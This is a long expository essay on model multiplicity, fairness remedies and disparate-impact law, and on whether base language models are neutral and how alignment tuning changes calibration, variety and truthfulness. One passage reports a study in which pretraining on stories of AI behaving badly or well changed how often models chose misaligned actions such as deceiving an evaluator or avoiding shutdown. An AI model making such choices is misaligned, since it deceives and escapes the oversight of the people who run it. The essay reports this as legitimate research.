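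Choosing the fairest near-best model reduced the disparity but did not eliminate it. Jain and colleagues divided the average number of chronic conditions among selected Black patients by the number among selected white patients. A ratio above 1 means that Black patients had to be sicker to be selected. The lowest ratio from any of the four methods was 1.12, while selecting the sickest patients first gave a ratio of 0.86 with the same success rate. One cause is that all the models gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients.

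The comparison is somewhat unfair because the ideal selection uses patients' diagnoses from the following year, which no hospital has when it allocates places. Part of the difference between 1.12 and 0.86 therefore comes from missing information, and a hospital can't remove that part just by choosing a different model. Jain and colleagues accept that such selections may be hard to find, but say that knowing they exist should prompt decision-makers to collect better information.

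### Remedies and the decisions they leave open

Black and colleagues propose that developers first write a "meta-rule" that states what an acceptable model must do and why. Their example for lending requires a model to be more than 95% accurate, use only recent banking activity, and have nearly equal true positive rates across groups, meaning that creditworthy people in each group have nearly the same chance of acceptance. Developers should also record the limits on their budget and data, so that others can judge whether they searched hard enough.

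A meta-rule should state the result the developer wants, because removing an input such as postcode may leave the difference between groups unchanged. A model can often reach the same predictions from other inputs. A dishonest developer could exploit this by searching for a model that uses only innocent-looking inputs and still refuses the same people.

Several models will usually satisfy the meta-rule, so the developer needs a further step. The table shows how each common remedy affects an applicant whom 30% of the remaining models would accept.

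| Remedy | What happens to the applicant | What the lender still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the models | She is refused | Which models get a vote |
| A new draw for each decision | She has a 30% chance each time | Whether people may reapply until they succeed |
| One draw, then the same model for everyone | She has a 30% chance, and the answer stays the same | How to keep its draw independent of other lenders' |
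| Abstaining when the models disagree | A loan officer decides | How much disagreement is too much |
| Searching for the least discriminatory model | It depends on which model the search finds | Which groups and measure of fairness to use, and how much accuracy to give up |

Black and colleagues think the right remedy depends on who is deciding. A majority vote suits a government, which has a special legal duty to be consistent. A new draw each time suits small, repeated decisions, such as which advertisement to show. Independent draws suit private lenders and employers, because if they all used the same vote, they would all refuse the same applicant. Reconciliation, which corrects models until they agree, has the same drawback if every lender ends up with the same forecasts.

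Jain and colleagues recommend a partial lottery for allocating scarce places. In their experiment, three-quarters of the places went to the patients a single model scored highest. A lottery distributed the rest among the next-highest scorers, with two patients for each place. In three of the four settings they report in detail, the partial lottery did better than all four ways of generating near-best models on each of their fairness measures. The share of places going to qualified patients fell by at most two percentage points. One argument for lotteries is that people with equally strong claims deserve an equal chance. The hospital still has to decide how many places to allot by chance, and the patients with the lowest scores are excluded from the lottery.

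Abstaining requires a rule for when a person should take over. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, published in September 2026, gives each case a score based on several models:

score = |average forecast − 0.5| − average change in the models' forecasts when the input changes slightly.

Cases that score below a chosen threshold go to a human reviewer. Suppose the models give an applicant an average repayment chance of 62%, and slight changes to her data move their forecasts by 5 points on average. Her score is 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07, so a human reviewer would look at her file if the threshold were 0.25. An applicant with an average forecast of 95% and a sensitivity of 1 point scores 0.44 and gets an automatic decision.

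The study tested the rule on language and tabular data. In its main example, copies of the language model BERT predicted whether two sentences meant the same thing. About 40% of wrong answers went unreviewed when the score came from a single model, compared with about 25% for three models and about 15% for all 100. Ten models gave most of the improvement, so a developer doesn't need to train hundreds. The method still misses cases where the models agree on a wrong answer with high confidence.

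The reviews also cost money. The study set the threshold so that the share of cases sent to people would not exceed the models' error rate plus 15 percentage points. For the lender, whose models have a 10% error rate, up to 25% of applications could go to reviewers. The study also assumed that reviewers always give the right answer. This is plausible for comparing sentences, but no loan officer can know who will default, so for loans the method may replace disagreement between models with disagreement between officers.

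Developers looking for a fairer model must also choose how to search for one. Champion (2025), in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, compares two strategies. In one, the developer uses their priorities to direct the search towards a particular balance of accuracy and fairness. In the other, the developer first maps the possible balances without applying any priorities. Both reliably find models that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no available model improves on them in one respect without being worse in another. Champion cites a test on income data in which neither strategy was consistently better. She concludes that developers must choose between them partly for other reasons, such as how much computation each requires and how closely the result matches their priorities. Those priorities are plainly value judgements, especially since common measures of fairness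 conflict, though the reasons for choosing a strategy may be modest and practical.

### The legal duty to look for a less discriminatory model

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it. Dai and colleagues describe how a disparate-impact case over credit, housing or employment usually proceeds:

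1. The person suing shows that a practice gives groups opportunities at different rates, for instance that a bank's model approves more men than women.
2. The company argues that the practice is a business necessity. With a predictive model, it often says that it needs the highest possible accuracy and that the difference between groups is the price.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same business need.

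Multiplicity weakens the company's argument at the second step and makes the third easier to satisfy, since an equally accurate model with a smaller difference between groups may well exist. In a 2024 article that Dai and colleagues discuss, Black and other scholars argued that companies should therefore have to search for such models before deploying any model. According to Jain and colleagues, some courts have already required defendants to make a reasonable search. It matters that the company does the searching, because an applicant who sues doesn't have the company's data or candidate models.

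It is less clear how much accuracy a lender must give up. Under the official commentary on ECOA, the test is whether the lender's need "cannot reasonably be achieved as well by means that are less disparate". Read strictly, "as well" limits the duty to equally accurate models, so the result may depend on how small a difference in accuracy the lender's test data can detect. Dai and colleagues report that case studies of such searches have treated losses of around two points as acceptable.

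The federal government has since retreated from enforcing the doctrine. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules under ECOA, proposed removing disparate impact from them. Workers can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. The doctrine is less secure in lending. As Black and colleagues note, ECOA does not mention disparate impact, and the doctrine rests on official guidance, which an agency can change. A US lender in 2026 therefore faces much less federal pressure to search for alternatives than in 2022, when Black and colleagues wrote.

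### Whether searching for fairness is unequal treatment

The 25 men who lost their loans in the earlier example have an obvious complaint, which is that they would have got the loans if they had been women. After the developer's changes, the lender refuses some men with a 53% chance of repaying and accepts some women with a 47% chance.

*Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) warned that courts would probably treat many fairness techniques as "algorithmic affirmative action" and might find that they violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The cases it reviewed, especially on university admissions, increasingly barred formal numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. In 2023 the Supreme Court went further and ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) found no clear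 answer to whether an employer may let an algorithm use race to offset a disparate impact it would otherwise have.

Kim argues that these discussions wrongly assume that any attention to race is discrimination that needs a special justification. Courts have allowed some attention to race, such as an employer's efforts to attract a more diverse group of applicants. In her view, the important question is when and how the developer uses race. Collecting better data about a group that the records cover poorly, or replacing a biased target, removes an unfair obstacle without preferring anyone. Giving the model each person's race when it makes its predictions is much harder to defend, and Kim thinks some methods of reducing bias are probably illegal.

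Choosing between two equally accurate models that both ignore sex falls between these cases. The lender compares the models' approval rates for men and women, but the model it picks applies the same rule to everybody. So a man who is denied a loan cannot point to a woman with the same file who got one.

He can still object to the lender's reason. If two candidates for a job are equally good, neither is entitled to it, yet an employer who picks one because of her race has discriminated. So the fact that he isn't entitled to model A does not by itself show that the lender may choose B because of which groups benefit. Kim's stronger point is that revising a rule before applying it to anyone differs from deciding between individuals. Whether that difference is enough to justify the lender's choice is partly a moral question about what equal treatment requires, which can't be settled by showing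 that the models are equally accurate.

Someone who rejects any attention to group results could recommend that the lender choose among the equally accurate models by lottery, so that sex plays no part in the choice. But if most of those models accept fewer women than men, the lottery will probably select one that does, and a lender that has seen the approval rates will know this before the draw.

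## Whether a language model is neutral before alignment tuning

A base language model is accurate if it correctly predicts the next words in its training text, which contains many claims about people, policies and history that may be false. According to premise 5 of the argument from multiplicity, such a model isn't neutral about those subjects, because developers could have made other models that predict text equally well but write different things about them.

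### What a base model is accurate about

Base training uses the logarithmic loss, −ln q, where q is the model's probability for the actual next token. Let p be the true distribution of continuations in the corpus, which is the whole collection of training text. The expected loss is then

E[−ln q] = H(p) + D(p ‖ q).

H(p) measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, which is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. So every corpus has exactly one best predictor, as the lender's past applicants did.

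Suppose 1,000 documents contain the words "The policy is", followed by "a disaster" in 700 and "a success" in 300. A perfect predictor gives "a disaster" a probability of 70%. Suppose the developer then adds a filter for rude language, which happens to remove 500 of the "disaster" documents and none of the others. Of the 500 left, 200 continue with "a disaster", so a perfect predictor for the new corpus gives it a probability of 40%.

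Each model is the best possible predictor for its own corpus and does worse on the other. On the filtered documents, the first has an average loss of 0.87 and the second 0.67. The probabilities they give to "a disaster", 70% and 40%, don't show whether the policy is bad, because they only reflect what people wrote in the documents the developer kept. The effect on readers can be larger than the change from 70% to 40% suggests, because software that always picks the most likely continuation will always write "a disaster" with the first model and "a success" with the second.

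A developer can change the percentage without deleting anything. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, write the usual training objective for a corpus with K sources as

L = (1/K) Σ α_k · (average of −ln p(x) over the documents x in source k),

where α_k is the weight the developer gives to source k. Suppose newspaper columns continue the phrase with "a disaster" 80% of the time and government reports do so 30% of the time. If 80% of the examples come from columns, the best forecast is 70%. If 20% do, it is 40%.

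Predicting text well often requires knowing facts. Most documents that contain "The capital of France is" continue with "Paris", so a good predictor has to learn that fact. A model learns the right answer this way when most writers agree on it, which is least likely for the political and moral questions on which people want a model to be neutral.

### How developers choose the text

The effect of the corpus is easiest to see in models trained on old text. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on English writing from 1700 to 1913. About 98% of the corpus's 54 billion tokens came from books in Harvard Library's collections. Because digitised old text is scarce, they repeated the corpus during training, for a total of 2.59 passes. The model gave lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1913 than to descriptions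 of earlier events. The probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model from Meta, changed comparatively little with the date.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, did something similar with text from before 1931. They also released a modern twin that, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page, has the same architecture and was trained with the same amount of computation. Comparing how well the twins predict text requires choosing whether to test them on old or new text.

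A model that accurately predicts the text in a corpus also predicts its prejudices. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. Two of them were prompted with a period phrase about "the Jewish question" in Galicia. The smaller one produced an antisemitic stock character, and the larger one imitated a demographic study with invented figures that contradicted each other. Because the prompt named the topic, this shows only that the models can produce such text when prompted. Given a neutral news opening, the larger model wrote a birth notice. But the paper counts the prejudice as evidence that the model had learned its target distribution, which is correct by the standard of text prediction.

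With modern corpora, developers make many of these choices through filters. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to look for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, in 12 corpora. Its share ranged from 0.18% of documents in a lightly filtered corpus to 0.0009% in one that keeps only highly educational pages. Those corpora differ in other ways too, but the effect of a single filter can be seen in C4, a widely used web corpus that exists with and without a block list of banned words. By the paper's counts, the list removed about 8% of all documents and 37% of those classified as African American Language. The classifier is imprecise, and native speakers who checked a sample found features of the variety in fewer than half of the texts. Most of the 16 other filters the team tested were also more likely to keep white mainstream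 English.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four filters on web sentences that at least one of the filters had flagged. A list of sexual words, which C4's developers had also used, flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged sentences that mentioned cisgender people slightly more often. Two students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The researchers had picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the 88.5% is not an error rate for the web as a whole.

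Some text is excluded from training data by accident. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) explains that language-identification software is unreliable for minority dialects and small languages. Some quality filters also score a document by how well a small model predicts it, which penalises writing unlike that model's training text.

Developers have practical reasons to filter training data, and these are stronger when computing power is limited. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), unfiltered data beat every filtered version only when the model was large enough and trained for long enough. For most of the filters, the smallest model seemed unlikely ever to do better on unfiltered data. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that for German, which has less text available, several passes over a small set of high-quality documents worked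 better than one pass over a larger, less filtered set. A developer with limited computing power can therefore justify filtering without mentioning politics, but this doesn't show that a list of sexual words is the right filter.

### The political content of the corpus

The policy example may exaggerate how much developers change a corpus's politics in practice. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the corpora behind three families of open models and used language models to label documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the documents used in base training had a political lean. Every corpus had between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one.

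The researchers then compared each corpus with the model trained on it. For eight policy issues, they measured the balance of documents as (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number that support a policy and O the number that oppose it. They measured the models' positions by collecting 2,160 answers to each of 239 statements from European voting guides. The average correlation between the balance of documents and the models' positions was 0.88. For the base version of Olmo 3, before alignment tuning, it was 0.92. For Pythia, an older model that gave many invalid answers, it was 0.66 and might have been due to chance.

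Rozado's tests, by contrast, found no left-wing lean in base models. Ceron and colleagues also describe the base models' positions as weak and inconsistent. Thousands of repeated answers may reveal a tendency that ten runs of a test would miss. Ceron and colleagues' correlations cover only eight issues and do not prove that the documents caused the models' positions.

The corpora agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.96 across the issues. Different filters mostly changed how strongly a corpus leaned on an issue, rather than the direction. This agreement does not establish that base models neutrally reflect what people write, or that developers' choices matter little, because the corpora draw heavily on the same kind of source, the English-language web, whose writers are not a random sample of any population. It is also unclear what a politically neutral corpus would contain. Ceron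 and colleagues argue that developers should disclose what their corpora contain, but do not recommend equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents.

### Equal loss and different behaviour

Premise 5, read strictly, requires base models that predict the same text equally well but behave differently. Models that differ only in their random seed are one example, and Chen and colleagues produced another by changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training.

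The training loss is an average over many sources, such as web pages, mathematics and code. Two models can have the same average loss even if one's weights are close to the best weights for each source and the other's are far from all of them. Chen and colleagues' optimiser tends to produce the first kind. On a 3-billion-parameter model, it left the training loss almost unchanged but raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 15% and on programming tasks by 4%.

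The model with the lowest loss may not be the best one to tune. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's weights small. In one group of billion-parameter models, the usual setting gave a loss of 2.609, and two stronger settings gave 2.621 and 2.706. After further training on reasoning tasks, the two models with higher losses did noticeably better.

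These experiments show differences in skill. There is less evidence that base models with equal loss differ in their politics or morals, since van der Wal and colleagues suspected that the differences in gender bias between models trained with different random seeds came mostly from unreliable tests. The case against a neutral base model relies more on differences between training corpora. Models trained on different corpora are not strictly tied in accuracy, because each predicts text from its own corpus better.

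### Partisan voices and moral distinctions

*The Neutral Mask*, by the political scientist Wendy Tam, compares what Llama 3.1 8B writes before and after tuning. Tam gave the base and tuned versions 84 sentence openings about disputed political issues, history, science and everyday matters such as how to cook a steak.

The base model's completions often favored one side, and which side depended on the opening. It continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and "Donald Trump's presidency was" with "a disaster for the environment". It wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". When an opening named the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the completion was in the foundation's voice. An opening about the American Civil Liberties Union led to text about what "we" do for prisoners. The tuned model responded to the political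 openings with descriptions or with arguments from several sides, though both versions gave similar advice about steak.

Tam also measured the models' internal activity. In earlier work, she had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the tuned model that separates Republican from Democratic messages. If h is the list of 4,096 numbers that the model computes at the 18th of its 32 layers, and ω is that direction, the score is

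s = h · ω,

with positive values on the Republican side.

| Scores for the 84 openings | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |

Tuning reduced the range by more than three-quarters. However, Tam learned the direction from the tuned model, and tuning changes how a model arranges its internal activity, so she warns against reading the base model's scores as degrees of partisanship. A comparison with Republican tweets supports her caution. Their average score was 0.080, with a standard deviation of 0.097, so the base model's score for the Heritage Foundation opening is about 12 standard deviations above that average. A few neutral words about a think tank can't be that much more partisan than politicians' own messages. The table shows that the tuned model varies less along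 this one direction, but a direction learned from the base model might give a different result.

The tuned model's scores also need careful interpretation. They average 0.169, which is on the Republican side, even though the model's text took no side. Tam traced about two-thirds of that average to a constant that came from the congressional tweets. Most of the rest came from a pattern linked to formal, numbered lists, which were more common in the Republican tweets.

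In another experiment, which depends less on the scores, Tam added a pattern associated with attacks on Joe Biden to each model's internal activity while it was writing. The base model then called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the tuned model still described their purpose. This suggests that the pattern has a partisan effect in the base model, although tuning largely disconnected it from the tuned model's output. The experiment used 12 openings and one small model, and Tam labelled the patterns by reading the tweets that activated them most. One pattern she labelled social-justice advocacy also responded to openings about breakfast and buying a car.

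Base models also distinguish between kinds of moral concern. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven base models and their tuned versions. They used a psychological theory that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they used about 200 short scenarios to compute a direction in every model's internal activity. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with that concern scored higher along the direction than other posts.

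All 35 combinations of base model and moral concern passed the test. The threshold was a 55% chance that a post with the moral label would outscore one without it. Guessing gives 50%, so some of the differences were small. Yu and colleagues also reported each result for the layer that separated the posts best. Tuning strengthened some of the distinctions and weakened others, depending on the model family.

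They conclude that moral structure comes from base training and that tuning rearranges it. This counts against the idea that tuning adds morality to a model that had none. But even a neutral model would need to tell an appeal to loyalty from an appeal to fairness to predict arguments well, and it could do so without favouring either.

### Whether the corpus still matters after identical tuning

If tuning supplied all of a model's values, two base models given the same tuning should behave alike. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. They say the usual assumption is that base training produces "a relatively neutral substrate".

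The researchers trained each model on about 550 billion tokens, using corpora that differed in their content about AI. One corpus was ordinary web text, and another left out most discussion of AI. The other two included invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly in one corpus and well in the other. The researchers then asked the models to choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving an evaluator or avoiding being shut down. They had written the invented documents to match one set of these questions, and used a separate set from textbooks to test whether the effect would carry over.

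| Corpus | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same tuning, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When Tice and colleagues also instructed the tuned models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI.

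Adding the stories only near the end of base training changed the base models' choices more than spreading them throughout, even though it used about a tenth as many invented documents.

One effect reversed after tuning, when the model that had read about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away. They ran each condition only once, because a run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. A gap between 45% and 51% could therefore be noise, though one between 45% and 9% is very unlikely to be. They also tested the models with multiple-choice questions instead of real tasks.

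Random choices would give 50%, so the first row can fairly be read as showing that the base model trained on ordinary text had almost no preference until someone added documents to create one. But removing documents also changed the model's choices, to 31% and 22% in the second row, without anyone adding an opinion. If the ordinary and reduced corpora are both just records of human writing, a defender of neutrality needs a reason to call one result neutral and the other biased.

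Differences between public base models can also remain after identical tuning. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. In one example, the same developer had trained a Llama reward model and a Gemma one on the same preferences. When the two scored one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, the Llama model gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom" and the Gemma model to versions of "Love". More generally, Llama reward models favoured words about individual achievement, and Gemma ones favoured words about relationships.

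Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training but remained after 77,000 comparisons, and largely removing it took roughly 100,000 or more. With a third family, Qwen, even 100,000 were not enough. These reward models started from versions that could already follow instructions, but the base models showed the same pattern. Llama and Gemma differ in design as well as training text, so the text may not be the only cause.

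### Many voices and no endorsement

The best argument that a base model is neutral is that it can write in many voices without endorsing any of them. Llama's base model could write as the Heritage Foundation or as the American Civil Liberties Union, depending on the opening text it was given. An antisemitic column written by a model trained on 19th-century Polish text is not the model's opinion, just as a passage quoted by a historian is not the historian's opinion. Nobody set out to give these models a view, whereas tuning is a deliberate attempt to change what a model writes.

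This defence does show that it is a mistake to attribute a single political position to a model whose side changes from one sentence opening to the next. It also identifies a real difference in intention. In Ward's terms, values were among the causes of the text and the model's output affects things people care about, but a developer who collects web pages need not have a political motive for including any of them. A base model may be the more faithful instrument for research on how people wrote in 1913, or on the range of opinions in a corpus.

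The claim about intention is weaker for the later steps. Someone who removes toxic pages, or repeats documents rated high quality as the Olmo 3 team did, is deliberately choosing what the model should learn from.

The claim about many voices also leaves out how often each one appears. A model that endorses no position can still produce one side's arguments far more often than the other's. An opening such as "Medicare for All would" does not identify a speaker, so what the model writes depends on which continuations were common in similar text. A reader who asks once gets one voice, usually a common one, and may never see the views of a group whose text the filters removed.

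No developer has an unfiltered corpus of all human writing, and one that did would still have to decide how to count copied text when setting the proportions of its training data. If 500 websites copy the same press release calling the policy a disaster, the developer can count it 500 times, because that is how often it appears, or once, because one person wrote it. Both rules are reasonable, and they lead to different perfect predictors.

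## What alignment tuning measurably changes

Alignment tuning starts from a model whose probabilities already depend on how its developers chose and weighted their training text. Critics say tuning makes the model overconfident, repetitive, less capable and politically slanted. Researchers can test each claim by asking a model the same questions before and after tuning.

### The common objective

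After supervised tuning, the stage that uses demonstrations, many developers train the model to earn higher rewards without moving too far from where it started. For a prompt x, they look for the answer probabilities π that maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y, π_ref is the reference model, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the size of the penalty for departing from the reference model. The reference model is usually the result of supervised tuning, not the base model.

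The best solution has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes β ln Z(x) − β · D(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same whatever the developer does, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*.

Suppose a reference model completes "The policy is" with "a disaster" 60% of the time and "a success" 40% of the time. The first answer has a reward of 0, the second has a reward of 1, and β is 1. The formula gives the answers weights of 0.6 × e⁰ = 0.6 and 0.4 × e¹ = 1.09. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.36 and 0.64. If the reference probabilities were 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the same rewards would give about 0.20 and 0.80.

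In both cases the reward multiplies the odds of "a success" by e, or about 2.7, but the tuned models still differ because the reference models did. A tuned model reflects both its reference model and the reward, and the penalty sets the balance between them. The first model would write "a success" only 42% of the time with β at 10, and more than 99.9% of the time with β at 0.1. Answers with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio at any β.

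*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to pursue this objective. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a separate reward model and then tunes the language model against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the solution to express the reward as β ln(π/π_ref) + β ln Z(x). The last term cancels between two answers to the same prompt, so a developer can train directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

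The formula does not cover all tuning. Supervised tuning has no such penalty, and some developers also leave it out of reinforcement learning. Real training also does not reach the exact solution.

### Confidence and accuracy

Rewarding correct answers can make a model overconfident even if the rewards contain no mistakes. Suppose a well-calibrated base model answers two-option questions and gives one option a probability of 60%, so that option is right 60% of the time. If the model draws its answers from these probabilities, it is right on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the questions. If it always gives the likelier option, it is right on 60%. A reward of 1 for each right answer therefore favours a model that is certain of answers that are wrong 40% of the time. The penalty for diverging from the base model limits this effect, but with the penalty's weight β at 0.1, the model's confidence still rises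 from 60% to about 92%.

Tuning a model to do well on benchmarks can also encourage it to guess when it doesn't know the answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites work by Kalai and colleagues, who point out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

The best-known early case is OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023. Tuning improved its factuality and made it behave more as the company wanted, but harmed its calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same pattern in newer models. They gave six open models four-option questions from 57 subjects, before and after tuning. To measure calibration, they sorted the models' probabilities into ten bands and computed

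calibration error = Σ (n_m/N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of predictions in band m and N is the total. The table gives results for the tuned models in the chat format that most people use.

| Model | Accuracy, base and tuned | Calibration error, base and tuned | Squared error, base and tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8%, 69.1% | 6.6%, 16.7% | 0.171, 0.201 |
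| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0%, 79.3% | 5.7%, 10.9% | 0.123, 0.143 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7%, 73.0% | 4.3%, 24.2% | 0.171, 0.246 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4%, 83.2% | 4.0%, 13.7% | 0.114, 0.143 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5%, 58.1% | 6.2%, 42.1% | 0.197, 0.416 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0%, 74.5% | 10.3%, 24.5% | 0.142, 0.245 |

Every tuned model answered more questions correctly than its base model but had a higher squared error. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so the tuned models' probabilities were worse forecasts overall. Which model is more accurate therefore depends on the loss function, even when the questions are the same. The tuned model is better for someone who only needs the top answer, but someone who has to decide when to trust an answer may prefer the base model.

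The calibration error rose by 15.8 percentage points on average. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran the tuned models without the chat format and found that tuning itself accounted for 13.1 of those points. The chat format added the rest, apparently because the models are overconfident in their own answers. When the researchers presented an answer as the model's own rather than the user's, the model's stated confidence in it was 16 to 27 points higher on average, depending on how they asked.

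Base models are well calibrated, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the logarithmic loss used in training. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its loss, and base training should find improvements this easy. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind remain. Extending this result to real models is a conjecture, which they support with more than 650 tests in which they drew 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning.

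This account predicts good calibration only for models trained with a suitable loss, and only on data like their training data. DPO and reinforcement learning use other objectives. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a Mistral model. The version tuned with DPO was badly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised tuning were better calibrated.

However, base models were underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made models more overconfident. But those models already had calibration errors above 30% on mathematics before this training, so it did not cause all of their miscalibration.

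### Variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* followed three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that began from the same base model. Developers had tuned Think on long chains of reasoning from two other models, Instruct on answers from a wider range of sources, and RL-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. The study collected 16 answers from each model to every prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

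| Version | Change at supervised tuning | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Stage not used | Stage not used | −7 | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's variety. The Think and Instruct versions went through the same three stages but lost variety at different stages. Instruct started from Think's supervised stage. Training on more sources restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. The study therefore links the loss to the data more than to any one method.

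*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), which fixed its hypotheses in advance, found a slightly different pattern in an older Olmo model. Variety fell at every stage from the base model to the final one, including reinforcement learning.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. A base model that gives five wrong answers and one right one is more varied than a tuned model that is right every time, but losing that variety is an improvement. The Olmo 3 study separated out this effect by measuring variety among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop in variety remained, so the correct answers had become more alike. On one programming test, only 38% of the drop remained.

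In creative writing, people may want variety. The Think and Instruct versions both lost about 63% of the base model's variety on story prompts, but a language model acting as judge rated their stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero versions kept nearly all the variety, but their stories were rated higher only about half the time. The Think and Instruct versions are therefore better than the base model for a reader who wants one good story, but worse for a writer who wants 16 different ideas.

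The study sampled all its answers at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely words more than the 1.0 recommended for the base model. Using one temperature made the comparison consistent, but probably understated how varied the base model's answers usually are.

### Capability, truthfulness and instructions

The Olmo 3 base model solved 56% of school mathematics problems per attempt, and the Think version solved 93%. With 16 attempts at each problem, every version solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once. Most of the Think version's gain therefore came from more reliably solving problems the base model could already solve.

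Tuning can also make rare solutions harder to find. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites research in which base models overtook versions tuned by reinforcement learning once both had many attempts. If a base model solves a hard problem on 1% of attempts, it has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 200. If tuning cuts that 1% to zero by concentrating on a more popular but wrong approach, more attempts won't help. The tuned model is still much better for someone who asks once.

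Broader tests show little sign of a general loss in performance. Bhatia and colleagues' models showed no decline on four standard benchmarks during supervised tuning, and accuracy rose in all six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested.

The results on truthfulness are mixed. Tuning improved GPT-4's factuality, but in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) found that it made four older models with up to 7 billion parameters less truthful. They tuned each model on about 100,000 examples from a public data set of human preferences for helpful and harmless answers, using supervised tuning followed by either PPO or DPO. Averaged over the models and both methods, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell by 25%. Leaks of private information that a user had asked the model to keep secret rose by 12%, and toxicity hardly changed.

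Li and colleagues also found that tuning raised the models' agreement with stereotyped statements from under 40% to over 80%, and cut the share of immoral actions they failed to recognize from 57% to about 39%. Both changes may have the same cause. Every action in the second test was wrong, so the correct answer was always yes. A model that simply said yes more often would do worse on the first test and better on the second. Li and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness made the models more inclined to agree with users. That tendency could also explain part of the improvement on the second test.

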